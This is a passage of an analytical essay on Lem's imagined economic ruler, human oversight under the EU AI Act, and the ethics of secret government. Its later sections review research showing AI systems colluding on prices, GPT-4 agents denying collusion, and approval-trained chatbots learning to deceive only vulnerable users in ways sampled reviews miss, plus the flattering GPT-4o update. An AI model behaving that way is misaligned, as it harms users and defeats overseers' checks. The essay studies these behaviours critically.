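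None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them, citing late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, even if the standards are late again.

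Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find the duty concerning automation bias rather weak. The provider must enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but the organisation using the system controls much of what causes it, such as how the work is organised. The duty is also hard to enforce, since proving that a reviewer was biased may require knowing what an unbiased one would have decided. Awareness may not be enough, because the participants who followed discriminatory advice in Gaudeul's experiment knew it was discriminatory.

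Article 14 would probably have stopped the water plan, since the overseers would have seen that a drug was about to enter the water supply and could have pressed the stop button. The tooth medicine would be harder to catch, because slower population growth helps the ruler do its job of keeping the standard of living high, so there is no anomaly or malfunction to notice. The overseers would also be working for whoever runs the ruler, so Lem's third objection remains.

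### Trials, audits and measures that can end

Lem's board judges each measure once, before it begins, so it has to foresee the harm. A better arrangement would start each measure on a small scale, compare the results with places that did not have it, and stop if anything got worse. The board could then see that something had gone wrong where people used the medicine, even if it knew nothing about genes.

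Staged trials limit how many people a mistake can hurt. Suppose a country has twenty provinces of equal size and a harm becomes visible after ten years. If the measure starts everywhere, the whole population is exposed before anyone notices. If it starts in one province, 5% are exposed, and researchers can compare that province with the other nineteen, a comparison they lacked with leaded petrol. But if the measure is good, 95% of the population waits ten years for it.

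Somebody other than the ruler has to measure the results, and should measure more than the ruler's target. Grimon and Mills, for example, judged the child protection algorithm on hospital records, although its designers had trained it to predict foster care. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out a framework for oversight, recommends checking a recruitment program's results for whole groups as well as for individual applicants. Independent measurement is the best answer to Lem's fourth objection, because a rise in illness will show up in hospital records however the ruler reached its target. If trials of this kind exposed 24 of the 30 hidden harms in the second example, six would remain beside the ten acceptable measures, and the chance of picking a harmful measure would fall from 75% to 37.5%.

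Outside audits are good at finding common errors, as in the Los Angeles court, but poor at finding rare ones. In the first example, the board passes about 9,490 decisions, one of them harmful. A random sample of 188 would have a 2% chance of including the harmful one. Auditors could also test the board by slipping in proposals they know to be harmful and counting how many it halts. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine have argued more generally for testing human oversight rather than assuming that it works. But such a test would overstate the board's performance, because auditors cannot plant harms that nobody recognises.

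Ben Green wants governments to settle some of these matters before they adopt an algorithm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people generally cannot do the checking the policies expect. He thinks the policies make things worse by giving officials a false sense of security about faulty algorithms. He would have each agency justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then get the public's approval. This partly answers Lem's third objection, since the public would have a say in who checks the machine and for what.

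The remaining safeguard is to use only measures that people can reverse, for example by having each one expire after five years unless the legislature renews it. This would work for taxes, subsidies and most medicines. It would fail for the tooth medicine. Everyone would have classed it as reversible because patients can stop taking it, but the mutated genes would stay in the population. Any trial a government is likely to run would also be too short to reveal harms that take generations to appear.

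These arrangements would still make the economic ruler much safer than the one Lem describes, because they would take away most of its authority. People would choose where to try each measure, which results to look at and whether to continue. Lem thought machines in that role could help with particular economic and administrative tasks, as long as society kept making the decisions about its own future.

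## Secret government and the right to decide

After the story of the tooth medicine, in the section "Cybernetics and Sociology", Lem concludes that machine regulation of a whole society is "possible yet undesirable". He could mean that the machine would do the job badly, an objection that a better machine would remove. Or he could mean that people should not hand over their decisions even to a machine that did the job well. Lem doesn't separate these objections, and his three main reasons support them to different degrees.

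### When something is untouchable

A regulator placed over an existing society has to work within that society's rules, so it can only choose among the states the society is able to reach. Lem compares this to evolution, which can make animals larger or more agile but can't produce a whale as agile as a flea. If private ownership is untouchable, the regulator has even fewer options. Lem imagines the "brain" of Beer's steel mill telling the owners that stability requires nationalising industry, or at least halving profits. If the owners refuse, force may be the only way left to stop the economy's swings, as Lem had already argued in *Dialogues*.

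Suppose a regulator has to take 30 units out of the country's spending to end a boom. It can take up to 20 from profits and up to 15 from wages before people resist, so it can end the boom without force. If the law then protects profits, only the 15 from wages is available without resistance. The regulator must either let the boom continue or take another 15 from workers who will resist.

This reason supports only the objection that the machine would fail, and a finance minister with the same limits would fail too. The reason is a good reply to people who hope a clever enough machine will spare them a conflict over ownership. Lem also says that tyranny, absolutism and fascism arose from attempts to contain such swings by force, but he offers no evidence for this broad claim.

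A regulator with the authority to change the system could escape the trap by abolishing private ownership. Lem distinguishes this kind of regulator from one that only maintains the system it receives. But giving a machine that authority would mean handing over one of the most important decisions a society makes.

### Wanting to know about the whole

Lem's next reason is that people object to having only the information they need to do their own jobs. A regulator works perfectly well when each part of the system has only that information, as in a machine or an organism, but people also want to know what is happening to their society.

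This supports the objection that machine rule would be wrong even if it succeeded, since the regulator could meet every target and people would still lack knowledge they want. But wanting to know something, such as a neighbour's salary, doesn't give anyone a right to know it. Lem needs to add that people can't judge how well they are governed without knowing about society as a whole. A worker who knows only his own wages and hours can't tell whether the government has kept wages up by secretly lowering the birth rate.

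Citizens' ignorance also makes failure more likely, because people who know little cannot warn a regulator that it is making a mistake. In *Stanislaw Lem, Rationalist and Visionary*, Jarzębski (1977) reads *Dialogues* as describing society as a system of information flows, in which any barrier to the flow causes serious disturbances.

Lem's next claim, that a non-human regulator "aims at various forms of cryptocracy", or hidden rule, does not follow. A regulator that can work with ignorant citizens need not keep them ignorant. It has a reason to do so only if they would use the information to defeat a measure. For example, a machine that retrained unemployed workers could publish everything it did. Cryptocracy is also not unique to machines, since the government that issues secret decrees in *Dialogues* practises it too.

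### Goals that change

Lem's remaining reason applies even to a society that sociologists have designed from scratch. The regulator and the society start with the same goals, but the society's goals later change and the two come into conflict. Lem's example is a society that has to choose between exploring space and redesigning the human body, which he calls "biological autoevolution".

If the founders told the regulator to spend 70% of the surplus on space and 30% on biology, and their grandchildren want the reverse, the regulator is failing by the grandchildren's standards. They could fix this by voting on its goals every five years, leaving the regulator to choose only the means. But the means can matter as much as the goals. Most people would probably have agreed with the goal behind the drug in the water, a high standard of living, even if they would have rejected the drug.

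The votes would also be a poor check if the regulator had changed the voters. In Lem's novel *Return from the Stars* (1961), every child must undergo "betrization", a procedure that removes aggression and, with it, the ability to take risks. Jarzębski describes how people then give up the conquest of space without feeling any loss. A vote on space travel in that society would show no conflict between people's goals and the policy. Anyone who still objects must argue that people should have decided for themselves whether to be changed, however satisfied they are now.

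Lem writes that society cannot give up "the burden of having to decide about its own fate". But his only argument is that people wish to make such decisions, and betrization shows that a wish can disappear.

### Cybernetic sociology

Lem's alternative is cybernetic sociology, in which researchers use feedback models to study societies but leave the decisions to people. He starts with customs such as initiation rites. An anthropologist wants to know what a rite means to the people who perform it, but Lem's sociologist would largely ignore the meaning and ask how the rite works as a regulator, including how much freedom it leaves people and how stable it makes the group. Lem thinks nearly all such customs, however irrational they look to outsiders, have served to make people's behaviour less varied, because variety can upset a society's equilibrium. He also thinks most societies, especially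 early ones, imposed far more restrictions than stability required. Too few restrictions would be as bad as too many, so the sociologist looks for the best level in between.

Lem expects no final formula for a society, only increasingly complex models. He sees black boxes as "an experimental training ground" where researchers could test a policy before a country adopted it, and reset the model after a disaster. He doesn't confine machines to research. Although he has just explained how a ruler might breed children with tails, he even allows "cybernetic rulers" with limited but extensive power over parts of social life.

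A model would have helped with the tooth medicine only if somebody had included the genes in it. A model built from the ruler's statistics would have predicted only fewer births, which the board had already heard about.

Keeping the right to decide also protects people less than it seems to. Suppose a model compares two housing policies. One would produce 50,000 homes and raise rents by 2%, and the other would produce 30,000 homes and lower rents by 1%. Parliament can choose either. But if the modellers left out travel to work, nobody will consider it, and if they tried twenty policies and showed only two, they have made most of the decision themselves. Lem says the sociologist's models are optimal for "freely chosen parameters", but he does not say who would choose them. If the sociologists do, they will have some of the power he wanted to keep from the machine.

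### Would a harmless secret be wrong?

To examine the objection that machine rule would be wrong even if it succeeded, suppose that the drug in the drinking water is as harmless as Lem says, that it keeps the standard of living from falling, and that nobody ever finds out.

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for such cases in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Under this test, an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if making the principle behind it public would defeat its purpose or provoke everyone to resist. The plan for the water clearly fails, since it works only as long as those who know about it keep it secret.

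The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) sets out well-known problems with the test. If the police announced the date of a raid on the mafia, the mafiosi would hide, but this hardly makes the raid unjust. The police can avoid the problem by stating a more general principle, for instance that they may keep the dates of raids secret. They can publish that without warning anybody in particular. But then the economic ruler can do the same. Suppose it announces only that it may sometimes treat the water secretly for the common good, and a fifth of all couples switch to wells. Using the earlier birth figures for the water plan, the average rises from 1.6 children to 1.76, still safely below the limit of 2. The general principle therefore passes Kant's test, at least as far as self-defeat is concerned, even though the specific plan fails it, and Kant does not say which of them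 to test.

Another problem is that a powerful enough ruler can pass the test. If the ruler also sealed the wells, it could announce the drug without weakening its effect, so the plan would no longer defeat itself. The couples would be worse off, because they would have lost their only way to avoid the drug. Kant knew that the strong have less need to hide their plans, and he did not claim that every principle that passes the test is just.

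The legal philosopher David Luban has suggested a repair, under which the fact that publicity would defeat a plan counts against it only if the people who would defeat it have good moral reasons. Mafiosi who hide from the police have no such reasons, but couples do if they fetch water from a well because they want to decide how many children to have. This gives the right answer in both cases, but it also makes secrecy much less important. The water plan is wrong because it takes a decision away from people entitled to make it, and the need for secrecy is only a sign that this may be happening.

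The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick took nearly the opposite view from Kant. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he argued that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, if that leads to more happiness. An occasional lie might do good, but if everyone recognised a right to lie, people's feeling against lying would fade and lies would multiply. Sidgwick added that this opinion about secrecy should itself stay fairly secret. Bernard Williams condemned the view as "Government House utilitarianism". *Secrecy in consequentialism* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2010) defends it as a view that anyone who judges actions by their consequences must accept. Brad Hooker, who also judges morality by consequences, disagrees. His reply, *Publicity in morality* (2010), defends the requirement that moral rules be fit for people to teach, acknowledge openly and use in justifying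 themselves to others.

On Sidgwick's view, the plan for the water would be right if the drug did no harm and the plan stayed secret. But Lem's ruler acts on partial knowledge, so it cannot be sure that the drug is harmless, and secrecy makes a mistake harder to find. A doctor who sees more patients with an unusual illness will not think to test for a drug she has never been told about. A follower of Sidgwick therefore has a practical reason to distrust secret measures, even without accepting that people have a right to know about them.

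Kant's test doesn't protect against a ruler that conceals something unknowingly, because the test applies to principles, and nobody has adopted a principle of spreading mutated genes. The ruler could publish its actual policy, which is to promote a tooth medicine correlated with fewer births.

John Rawls asked for more than Kant did. In his theory of justice, the principles that govern a society's institutions must be public, meaning that everyone knows them and knows that everyone else does too. People must also be able to get the facts they need to work out what the principles require of them and to check, at least roughly, how far others comply. A ruler could easily publish a rule against altering human heredity, but Rawls's last condition would not be met if nobody could tell whether the ruler was obeying it. His view therefore gives some support to the independent measurement that Lem's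 board lacked. It does not support demanding that people know every effect of every policy, which no government could ensure.

G. A. Cohen objected that justice doesn't always have to be checkable. If a husband says his back hurts too much for him to wash up, his wife may be unable to compare his pain with the chores she has done. It is still unjust for him to leave her more than her share for no good reason, and Cohen thinks a sincere effort to be fair is enough. This is plausible for a couple who know each other well. But a regulator that picks measures by their correlation with a target makes no effort to be fair, so citizens can judge it only by its results.

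The dispute over nudging concerns measures much milder than a drug in the water. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any of the options, as when an employer enrols new staff in a pension scheme unless they decline. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea in *Nudge* (2008), borrowed a publicity principle from Rawls, which says that a government should not use a nudge it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. The philosopher Luc Bovens pointed out that even when a government follows this principle, people may know that it uses nudges and still not recognise the one influencing them in a canteen, and that some nudges work best when nobody notices them.

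A pension default would pass even a strict version of the test, because most people who learn about it will probably stay enrolled, and the rest can leave. Under the water plan, a couple who don't know about the drug can't decline it. Lem's ruler could also have used nudges to make small families more common, and wouldn't have needed the drug if those had been enough.

### Danaher's threat of algocracy

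Publicity may not be enough if people cannot understand what the government publishes. In his 2016 article *The Threat of Algocracy*, John Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms collect and organise the information for public decisions, and so limit how people can take part. He argues that legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. He therefore sees this reliance as a threat to legitimacy, even if the decisions get better.

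Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse, where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is free shelf space. Unrelated products sit side by side, and workers need the algorithm to find anything. They understand that the system's purpose is efficiency, but they cannot follow how it works. Danaher thinks something similar could happen in government. If a program finds likely tax evaders, citizens should be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though they don't have to read the code. Knowing the program's purpose would not be enough. By this test, the economic ruler could not satisfy citizens by telling them that it keeps the standard of living high.

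Danaher distinguishes concerns about opacity, his subject, from concerns about hiddenness, by which he means the covert collection of people's data. Lem's two cases don't fit this distinction. In the first, a measure is knowingly concealed, rather than the collection of data. Meeting Danaher's demand for comprehension would expose such a measure, but not the effect of the tooth medicine in the second case, which no one could discover by examining the machine.

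An obvious reply to Danaher is that nobody understands most of the public decisions that affect them, and that we already rely on experts to explain those decisions and often to make them. Danaher accepts this but calls it a compromise we should overcome if we can, and he worries that data mining will widen the gap between experts and everyone else. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) defends the less demanding position that legitimacy comes in degrees, and that those in power can increase it by giving explanations ordinary citizens can use to judge whether a decision followed a proper procedure. For instance, a citizen could then know that a court had examined the tax program without knowing how the program weighed each factor.

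Danaher also doubts that people should reject algorithms outright. Algorithms can find patterns of tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss, and they may sometimes be less biased than officials, although programmers can build in their own biases. But he finds no easy way to keep these benefits without the loss of understanding. Human review, for example, would give power to the few people able to do it. Giving every citizen a personal program to interpret the government's programs might increase deference to machines. He cites chess, where top players could be poor partners for a computer because they second-guessed it too often. Lem's cybernetic sociology has the same difficulty, since few citizens could check a model of the whole economy.

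*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) comes closer to Lem's distinction by separating opacity that comes from complexity from the deliberate withholding of information under trade-secret law. It treats both as defects of legitimacy because both prevent people from connecting a decision with acceptable reasons. The remedies differ, however, because a court order can make a government release a document but cannot produce reasons that nobody has.

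### Human governments keep secrets too

Most of these objections also apply to human rulers, who act on partial knowledge too. As *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues, the public usually sees only what agencies and firms produce, not the compromises and omissions behind it. Freedom-of-information laws let governments withhold documents on grounds such as defence, privacy or trade secrets. American agencies can even decline to say whether a document exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response. A machine that replaced ministers would be replacing a government that is already partly secret.

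Some official secrecy is useful. According to research cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, expert advisers who care about their careers are less likely to contradict a respected colleague when the public is watching. The political theorist Jon Elster recommends that constitution drafters work partly in closed committees, where they can discuss seriously, and partly in open assembly, where any bargain has to survive public scrutiny. Lem's board of advisers might stop more bad measures if its members could argue in private. But this kind of secrecy covers who said what before a decision that is then made public, whereas in the plan for the water the ruler hides the decision itself.

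Suppose that a government of ministers hides twenty harmful measures a year and a machine would hide five. Anyone whose only worry is hidden harm should prefer the machine. Lem could answer that people can question ministers and that officials sometimes leak secrets. But if the machine were built with readable records, engineers could search them, and might learn more than a parliamentary committee learns by questioning a minister, who may not remember. A readable machine under independent inspection might therefore be an improvement where concealment is knowing, but neither questions nor records help with unknowing concealment until somebody suspects an effect.

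The comparison is less favourable to the machine on the question of who decides. Voters don't make most decisions under a human government either, but they can remove the people who do. They could have the same power over a machine if the law let them replace it or change its goals at each election. Lem's argument is strong against a machine that people cannot dismiss, but much weaker if they can dismiss it and know enough to tell when they should.

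### Three of Lem's novels as hard cases

That answer requires that people know who governs them, can judge the results, and can change the arrangement. In three novels, Lem imagined societies in which one of these conditions is missing.

In *Eden* (1959), astronauts from Earth land on a planet whose inhabitants do not know who rules them. As Jarzębski recounts, the rulers had tried to replace the population with mutants they had designed. The experiment failed, and the rulers decided that the faulty mutants must die. They stay in power by blocking and distorting information and by removing phrases from the language. The mutants, for example, are called "sick persons", which makes it hard to talk about the failed experiment.

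The killing is enough to condemn this government, but even if the experiment had worked and everyone had benefited, the inhabitants would still have had nobody to question or remove. Requiring the government to publish its plans would not help much, since people cannot argue about a plan if they have no words for it. The astronauts consider freeing the planet by force but decide against it, partly because they expect they would end up killing anyone who resisted. Intervening would also have meant deciding the inhabitants' future for them.

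In *The Futurological Congress* (1971), drugs take away people's ability to judge. At the end of the 21st century, several billion people live in awful conditions but believe they are in paradise. Beer's dials, on which television viewers could show whether they were happy, would all point to "happy". If the rulers were supposed to provide good living conditions, they have failed. But if nobody could improve the conditions, telling people the truth would only make them miserable, and Sidgwick's argument for secrecy would be at its strongest.

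But only the rulers can judge whether anything can be done, since people who cannot see how crowded their world is will not look for a remedy. The rulers could also have asked for consent. They had no need for secrecy if the drugs would still work on people who knew about them, and some people might well have accepted, just as a dying patient may choose a strong painkiller that clouds her mind. But their consent would not settle the matter for their children, who would grow up under the drugs, never able to judge the alternative.

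In *Observation on the Spot* (1982), Lem imagines a country that has filled its surroundings with microscopic devices that stop people from injuring one another. The inhabitants know about the devices, so objections to secrecy don't apply. Most objections about failure don't apply either, because the devices work. This makes the novel the best test of whether people have a right to decide, beyond being safe and well informed.

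It matters a good deal whether the inhabitants can change what the devices prevent. Somebody had to define injury, and the definition has to allow surgery and perhaps boxing. A later generation might disagree with its treatment of assisted dying. If the definition is fixed, Lem's point about changing goals applies fully, even though nothing is hidden. If a parliament can amend it, the devices are more like a perfectly enforced law against violence, which most people would probably welcome.

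They would still lose the ability to break the law when the government itself is unjust. If the parliament became a tyranny and refused to amend anything, its subjects could not fight it. Kant might not have minded. He thought rebellion was always wrong, because no people could set up a government while announcing in advance that they meant to revolt on occasion. But anyone who thinks people may sometimes overthrow a tyrant by force has a reason to refuse the devices, even if they would save many lives in the meantime.

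## Evidence that optimizing systems steer people without intending to

Lem's case against the economic ruler depends on the claim that a machine optimizing a number can change people's behaviour or circumstances in ways that neither the machine nor its owners have a record of. Thalidomide and leaded petrol are not evidence for or against this claim, because neither involved a machine searching for measures to take.

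Researchers can now study systems that search for ways to meet a goal. Sellers use programs that adjust prices to raise profits, social media companies rank posts to hold people's attention, and developers have trained chatbots on users' approval. In each case it matters whether anyone intended the effect, whether the people affected noticed it, and whether it was large enough to count as regulating a society.

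### How pricing programs learn not to compete

Two rival sellers would both earn more if they kept their prices high, but each can gain for a while by undercutting the other. Cartels deal with this by agreeing on prices, which is usually illegal. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market to test whether programs could keep prices high without such an agreement.

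They used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. In the main version, each seller's program chooses among 15 prices and remembers only what both sellers charged in the last period. There are 15 × 15 = 225 combinations of last prices, so the program keeps a table with 225 rows, one for each situation, and 15 columns, one for each price it could charge next. Each of the 3,375 cells holds an estimate, *Q*, of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After every period the program updates the cell it has just used:

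new *Q* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q* + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best *Q* in the next situation)

Here *α* is the learning rate, 0.15 in the researchers' main example, and *δ* is the weight on future profit, 0.95. If a cell holds 6, the seller earns 0.3, and the best cell in the next row holds 6.2, the new value is 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 6.2), or about 6.03. The program chooses prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the price with the highest value in its row. Nothing in the table refers to customers or an agreement.

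The researchers compared the result with two benchmarks: the competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more in a single period by changing its own price, and the monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would choose.

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Over 1,000 sessions the average profit gain was 85%. It was still 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

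The programs kept prices high by punishing price cuts. Suppose each unit costs 1 to make and both sellers charge 1.78, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. By the simulation's demand formula, each earns about 0.32 a period. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price to 1.58, it took customers from its rival and earned about 0.35. The rival then dropped its price to about 1.55 on average, the first program charged about the same, and both earned about 0.25. The first program therefore gained 0.03 in the period of the cut and lost 0.07 in the next period alone. Prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven periods. More than 95% of such cuts were unprofitable. Programs with no memory of past prices, which could not punish cuts, made only modest gains.

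Nobody had told the programs to do this. The researchers could read every cell of the tables, but they found the strategies hard to describe because the strategies differed so much from session to session. This is close to unknowing concealment, since a table shows what a program will charge next but not what buyers lose. Buyers would see the price but not what it would have been under competition.

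The simulation is much less convincing as a forecast. With mid-range settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or eight years if prices changed every five minutes, although prices began to rise much earlier. The programs also learned strategies that worked mostly with one partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired them with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The programs then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

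### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for a similar effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The stations must report every price change to a public register but don't have to say whether a program made it, so the researchers had to infer which stations had adopted the software.

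Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explained the method in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They looked for sudden changes in four of a station's pricing habits: how often it changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it responded to the oil price and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these habits had their sharpest changes within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

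Adopters might have raised their margins anyway, perhaps because they had better managers. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted whether each station would adopt the software from the share of its brand's stations that had done so. This method assumes that a brand's headquarters does not base its decision on one station's circumstances. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

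The increase appeared only at stations with competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if every station adopted the software, and did not rise if only some did. If the software had only forecast demand better, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors, so the pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. Where every station had adopted it, stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. An earlier working paper version of the study (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) found that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software, which would fit programs that learned slowly from experience.

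It is less clear whether anyone intended the effect. Station owners presumably bought the software to earn more, and some may have hoped it would end price wars. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the brands or software companies. They also can't tell whether competing stations used the same supplier, which could have coordinated its customers' prices. If each owner acted alone, most countries' laws would not forbid it, because competition authorities look for communication between firms.

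Drivers could compare current prices on their phones, but they could not see what the stations would have charged without the software. The working paper estimated that prices rose by 4 cents a litre in two-station markets where both stations had adopted the software. A household that buys 1,000 litres a year would pay €40 more. This adds up to a lot of money across many households, but people can still live much as they did before.

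### Language models that set prices

Language models do not need years of training in a particular market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents into a market with the same demand formula as the Q-learning simulation. In each of 300 periods, an agent received up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous period. Its instructions were to maximise the user's long-run profit. The instructions did not suggest cooperating with the rival or avoiding price wars, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

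Prices consistently ended above the competitive level, but small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far above. Instructions mentioning that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume led to lower prices than instructions that only repeated the goal of profit.

The agents' notes partly explain the result. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether the notes affected prices, the researchers reset the simulation to an earlier point, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence warning against a price war, and resumed the run. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

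Unlike Lem's ruler with the tooth medicine, the agents put part of the reason for the high prices in writing. But about one in 370 of the notes' 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, so a merchant could easily have missed the explanation. Asking the model would not have helped either. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, its answer was no. Fish and colleagues conclude that merchants could all act in good faith and still charge cartel-like prices.

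They repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. The average price was 1.79, against a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Average profit was 27.19, where competition would give 22.29 and monopoly 33.75, so the profit gain was

(27.19 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) ≈ 43%

This is about half of what the Q-learning programs achieved, but the models got there within 300 periods.

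Optimizing for profit does not always raise prices, however. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which the cheapest seller gets all the customers. They first paired seven standard learning methods with one another and with themselves. After ten million periods, prices were near the competitive level in 25 of the 28 pairings. With language models, the outcome depended on how the seller set them up. Models that received the full price history and chose a new price every period could keep prices high. Models that received only a summary and set probabilities for different prices every 25 periods moved towards competition when they faced each other.

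This result weakens the claim that pricing software will generally harm buyers, but it also suggests how that harm could spread without anyone planning it. A merchant who tries several set-ups and keeps the most profitable might end up with one that weakens competition, without knowing why it earns more. The merchant would be selecting measures by their results, as Lem's ruler does. The evidence so far comes from simulated customers who follow a formula, and real customers might respond differently.

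### Ranking posts to hold attention

Social media companies often rank posts by how likely people are to click on them or reply, as a proxy for what people want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the posts Twitter's engagement ranking selected with those users would have seen in chronological order. The ranking favoured emotional posts hostile to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the political posts the ranking selected.

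Twitter's engineers could have produced this result without wanting to make anyone angry, since a ranking that promotes whatever gets replies will promote hostility if hostility gets replies. Users in the study could tell researchers how a post made them feel, but an ordinary user sees only one version of the feed and can't tell what the ranking has changed. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced the angry and hostile posts, but it may have unintentionally shown people more posts that matched their views.

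The audit doesn't show whether a feed changes people's attitudes after they stop reading. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested this on X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Its 1,256 participants used a browser extension that rearranged the feed as it loaded, so the study did not need the company's permission. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. For ten days, the extension moved these posts down for some participants and up for others.

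According to Northeastern University, participants who saw fewer of these posts became about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more became about 2 points cooler. The extension did not remove any posts. Chenyan Jia, a Northeastern researcher who worked on the study, said that participants could not notice the reranking.

The experiment is good evidence that the order of posts can change people's feelings without their noticing. It is weaker evidence about X's own ranking, because the researchers chose which posts to move and by how much. It is more relevant to Lem when read with the audit, which found that an engagement ranking promotes similar posts on its own. The effect was also small, enough to move a person's rating of the other party from 30 to 28 or 32. Ten days is too short to tell whether the change would fade or grow.

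A larger study, published in *Science* in 2023, found no such effect. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but their political attitudes did not change measurably. The two results are compatible because a chronological feed changes many things at once, and the effects may cancel out, whereas the browser extension moved only one kind of post.

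Neither experiment could measure how ranking affects a country as a whole, because the participants' friends, newspapers and politicians continued to respond to the usual feeds. If politicians had become more hostile because hostile posts spread further, both groups would have been exposed to the change, as with leaded petrol, and comparing them would have missed it. This explains how a large effect could go undetected, but it does not show that there is one.

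### Chatbots trained on approval

Training a chatbot on its users' ratings rewards it more directly for influencing them, because they supply the ratings. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned approval. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

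A small calculation shows why training favours this kind of targeting. Suppose that 60% of all users approve of an honest answer. Of the vulnerable 2%, 95% approve of a manipulative answer, but only 20% of the others do. Manipulating everyone would reduce approval to

0.02 × 95% + 0.98 × 20% = 21.5%

Manipulating only the vulnerable users would raise it slightly:

0.02 × 95% + 0.98 × 60% = 60.7%

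The improvement is less than one percentage point, but training that rewards approval will tend to produce it if the model can tell the users apart. The behaviour would be easy to miss. Among a million users, 20,000 would be vulnerable, but a reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none of theirs.

The users in this experiment were simulated, so it showed what training can produce in a model but not any effect on people. A milder version occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which helped weaken another signal that had kept flattery in check.

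OpenAI had not intended to make the model flatter users, and its tests before release had mostly looked good. But many users noticed immediately and complained. Their reaction is evidence that people don't always overlook an optimizing system's side effects. However, the flattery was obvious, and the users could compare the model with the one they had used the week before. A gradual change, or one aimed at a few users, would be less obvious and harder to compare with what came before.

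In experiments that Myra Cheng and colleagues reported later in 2025, some participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. The researchers had made the chatbot flattering on purpose, so the experiments do not show that training on approval caused these effects. They show that users can give high ratings to answers that harm them. Some of the harm also falls on the other person in the quarrel, who does not use the chatbot and so cannot rate its answers. Lem's steel mill had the same defect when it had no input from a competitor's town.

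### From a market to a society

The best-supported part of Lem's premise is that a system can find a harmful tactic because it raises the metric the system optimizes, even if nobody asked for that tactic. The pricing simulations and the experiment on simulated chatbot users both show this directly, and in the Q-learning simulations the researchers could rule out hidden instructions. There is also reasonable evidence that people can fail to notice how such a system affects them. It is much harder to establish outside the laboratory that an effect was both unintended and unnoticed. The owners of the German petrol stations may have wanted the result, and ChatGPT's users complained within days.

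Nothing in this research supports the further claim that such a system could control a whole society. The two simulated sellers do regulate prices on a tiny scale, bringing them back up after a forced cut, but a third firm that enters and leaves at random weakens this effect considerably. A regulator of public opinion would have to push hostility back up after something else had reduced it, and none of the feed experiments tested whether a ranking would do that.

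The systems also serve owners with different goals. A petrol station's program raises the station's margin but cannot affect how its customers vote or how many children they have. None of these studies examined a system with nearly as much reach as Lem's economic ruler.

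## Goodhart's law and badly specified goals

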